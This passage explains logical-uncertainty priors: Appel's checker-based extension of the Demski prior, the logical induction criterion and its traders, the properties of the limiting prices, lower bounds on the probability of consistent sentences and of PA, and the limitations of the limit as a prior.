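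This doesn't conflict with the limits on computable priors, because Eisenstat's initial distribution is not fully coherent. For example, it gives a positive probability to the negation of ∀x x = x, since propositional logic alone doesn't refute it.

### Can it learn to trust a program?

The modified Demski prior draws programs that print lists of sentences, so an obvious extension would do the same here. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Alex Appel argues that we then couldn't know in advance how long a calculation would take, because however long we waited, a fairly probable program might still print the sentence φ.

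Appel instead draws programs that check sequences of sentences within a time limit. One such checker might reject every sequence that contains both "program t prints φ" and ¬φ. Each round of the process has the following steps:

- Draw a checker, and add it to a pool if it accepts the sentences so far.
- Draw a sentence φ, and remove every checker that rejects both φ and ¬φ as the next sentence or runs out of time.
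- Choose between φ and ¬φ at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights of the checkers that accept only that one.
- Remove the checkers that accepted only the other.

A checker that describes a real pattern in the proofs stays in the pool and should gain influence as its rivals disappear. The reasoner could then learn to trust what program t prints, without giving a positive probability to everything it will ever print.

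Appel only sketched why this should work, and later found a problem. A useful checker can end up rejecting both φ and ¬φ because it detects some contradictions too late. The process then removes that checker, so the prior can become nearly certain that a pattern which has always held will eventually fail.

A computable prior that respects the connectives cannot give positive probability to all the theorems of PA being true together. If it did, a randomised program could use it to print a complete extension of PA with positive probability, and Jockusch and Soare proved that no program can. A computable prior can give positive probability to all the axioms of PA being true, because a program can recognise them. If each axiom is written so that it begins with a quantifier, the connectives do not link it to the others, and the prior can give probability one tenth to all of them being true. This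 does not ensure that the theorems that follow from the axioms are also all true with positive probability.

### Prices that no fast program can exploit

*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices instead of conditioning on proofs. A program lists the theorems of the base theory one by one. On day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

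A trader is a program that decides on each day n which shares to buy or sell at the current prices, and it runs in time polynomial in n. We value its shares under every truth assignment that the connectives and the theorems listed so far allow. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

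The criterion is a weaker version of an argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Under the criterion, a set of bets counts against the reasoner only if a fast program can find it.

Under this restriction, the reasoner still forms good beliefs about unproved theorems. Suppose that a fast program prints theorems φ₁, φ₂, ..., and that the proof of φₙ takes far longer than n days to appear. If the price of φₙ on day n were below, say, $0.90 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait for the proof, gain at least 10 cents, and then look for the next cheap share. It would never risk more than 90 cents, but could gain without limit. The restriction rules this out, so the price of φₙ on day n must tend to $1. The approximations to the modified Demski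 prior had the same property.

The reasoner also learns frequencies, as in the Benford test. If no fast program can predict the late digits of π, the reasoner's probability that the n-th digit is a 7 tends to 10% as n grows.

The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. The algorithm goes through a list of all traders and combines them into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Every day, it sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

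### The limit of the prices

The price of each sentence converges. If it were below $0.40 infinitely often and above $0.60 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other, but the limiting price of φ ∨ ψ is 10 cents less than the sum of theirs. A trader could wait for the proof that they exclude each other, and then buy a share of φ ∨ ψ and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day. The payouts would cancel out whatever the truth values were, so the trader would gain about 10 cents a day. If φ ∨ ψ were too expensive, the trader could do the reverse.

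By Gaifman's theorem, the limiting prices therefore define a distribution over complete theories. This distribution is limit-computable, since a program computes each day's prices, so over PA it gives some true Π₁ sentences probability below 1.

*Logical Induction* proves that, for some positive constant C, every sentence consistent with the base theory has a limiting probability of at least C · 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length in bits of any program that prints the sentence. The bound is higher for sentences with shorter descriptions. Every unprovable sentence has a limiting probability below 1, because its negation is consistent with the base theory and the same bound applies to it. The paper also proves that every computably listable set of axioms consistent with the base theory has positive probability.

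A single trader is enough to prove both results. For every program p of b bits and every k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the trader watches the prices of the conjunctions of the first few sentences that p prints. The first time one of these conjunctions costs less than 2⁻ᵇ⁻²ᵏ dollars, the trader buys 2ᵏ shares of it for at most 2⁻ᵇ⁻ᵏ dollars. If no program is the beginning of another, these purchases cost at most $1 in total.

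Suppose that no constant C works for all consistent lists. Then for every k, the conjunction of some list is priced low enough for the trader to buy 2ᵏ shares of it. These shares are worth 2ᵏ dollars if every sentence on the list is true, and no theorem ever rules this out, because the list is consistent with the base theory. The trader's possible gains are therefore unlimited, while its losses are at most $1, which violates the criterion.

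If the base theory is Robinson arithmetic, PA therefore has positive probability, without the extra symbols that the original Demski prior needed. In the following table, b is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence or the axioms of PA:

| Distribution | Minimum for a consistent sentence φ | Minimum for PA, in the bare language of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Demski prior | w(φ) | none proved |
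| Modified Demski prior | 2⁻ᵇ | 2⁻ᵇ |
| Limit of logical induction | C · 2⁻ᵇ | C · 2⁻ᵇ |

The limit also does at least as well as Solomonoff's universal prior M at predicting sequences. If the bits of a sequence are open sentences, there is a positive constant α such that the limit gives every initial string x a probability of at least αM(x). The reverse bound fails for every positive constant. This guarantee is stronger than the exponential equivalence that Demski conjectured for his original prior.

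### What the limit lacks as a prior

The constant C makes these bounds less informative than they look. For the modified Demski prior, the length of a program that prints Con(PA) gives a definite minimum probability. For logical induction, C depends on the algorithm, and the paper gives no useful value for it. We know the limit only as the value the prices approach, and there is no simple process, like drawing random sentences, that we could work through by hand for a small language.

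The criterion doesn't determine a unique distribution either. Listing the traders in a different order changes their weights, which can change the prices of undecided sentences. The order in which the theorems appear can also affect the prices, and the prices aren't guaranteed to have the same limit under different orders. With Eisenstat's prior, the limit depends only on which theorems appear and on the probability of drawing each sentence.

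Logical induction also has no initial distribution from which its later probabilities follow by conditioning. When a new theorem appears, the algorithm calculates new prices, which generally differ from the old ones conditioned on the theorem. Its prices therefore don't form a prior in the usual sense until the limit, when every theorem already has probability 1. Conditioning does work for new axioms. If ψ is consistent with the base theory, the ratios of the price of φ ∧ ψ to the price of ψ, capped at 1, meet the logical induction criterion for the base theory with ψ added. Their limits are the ordinary conditional probabilities given ψ.

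*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has only poor bounds on how fast it converges, and does not select which questions are worth thinking about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to choosing actions without knowing all logical truths. In this theory, each hypothesis pairs recommended actions with promised rewards. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards.
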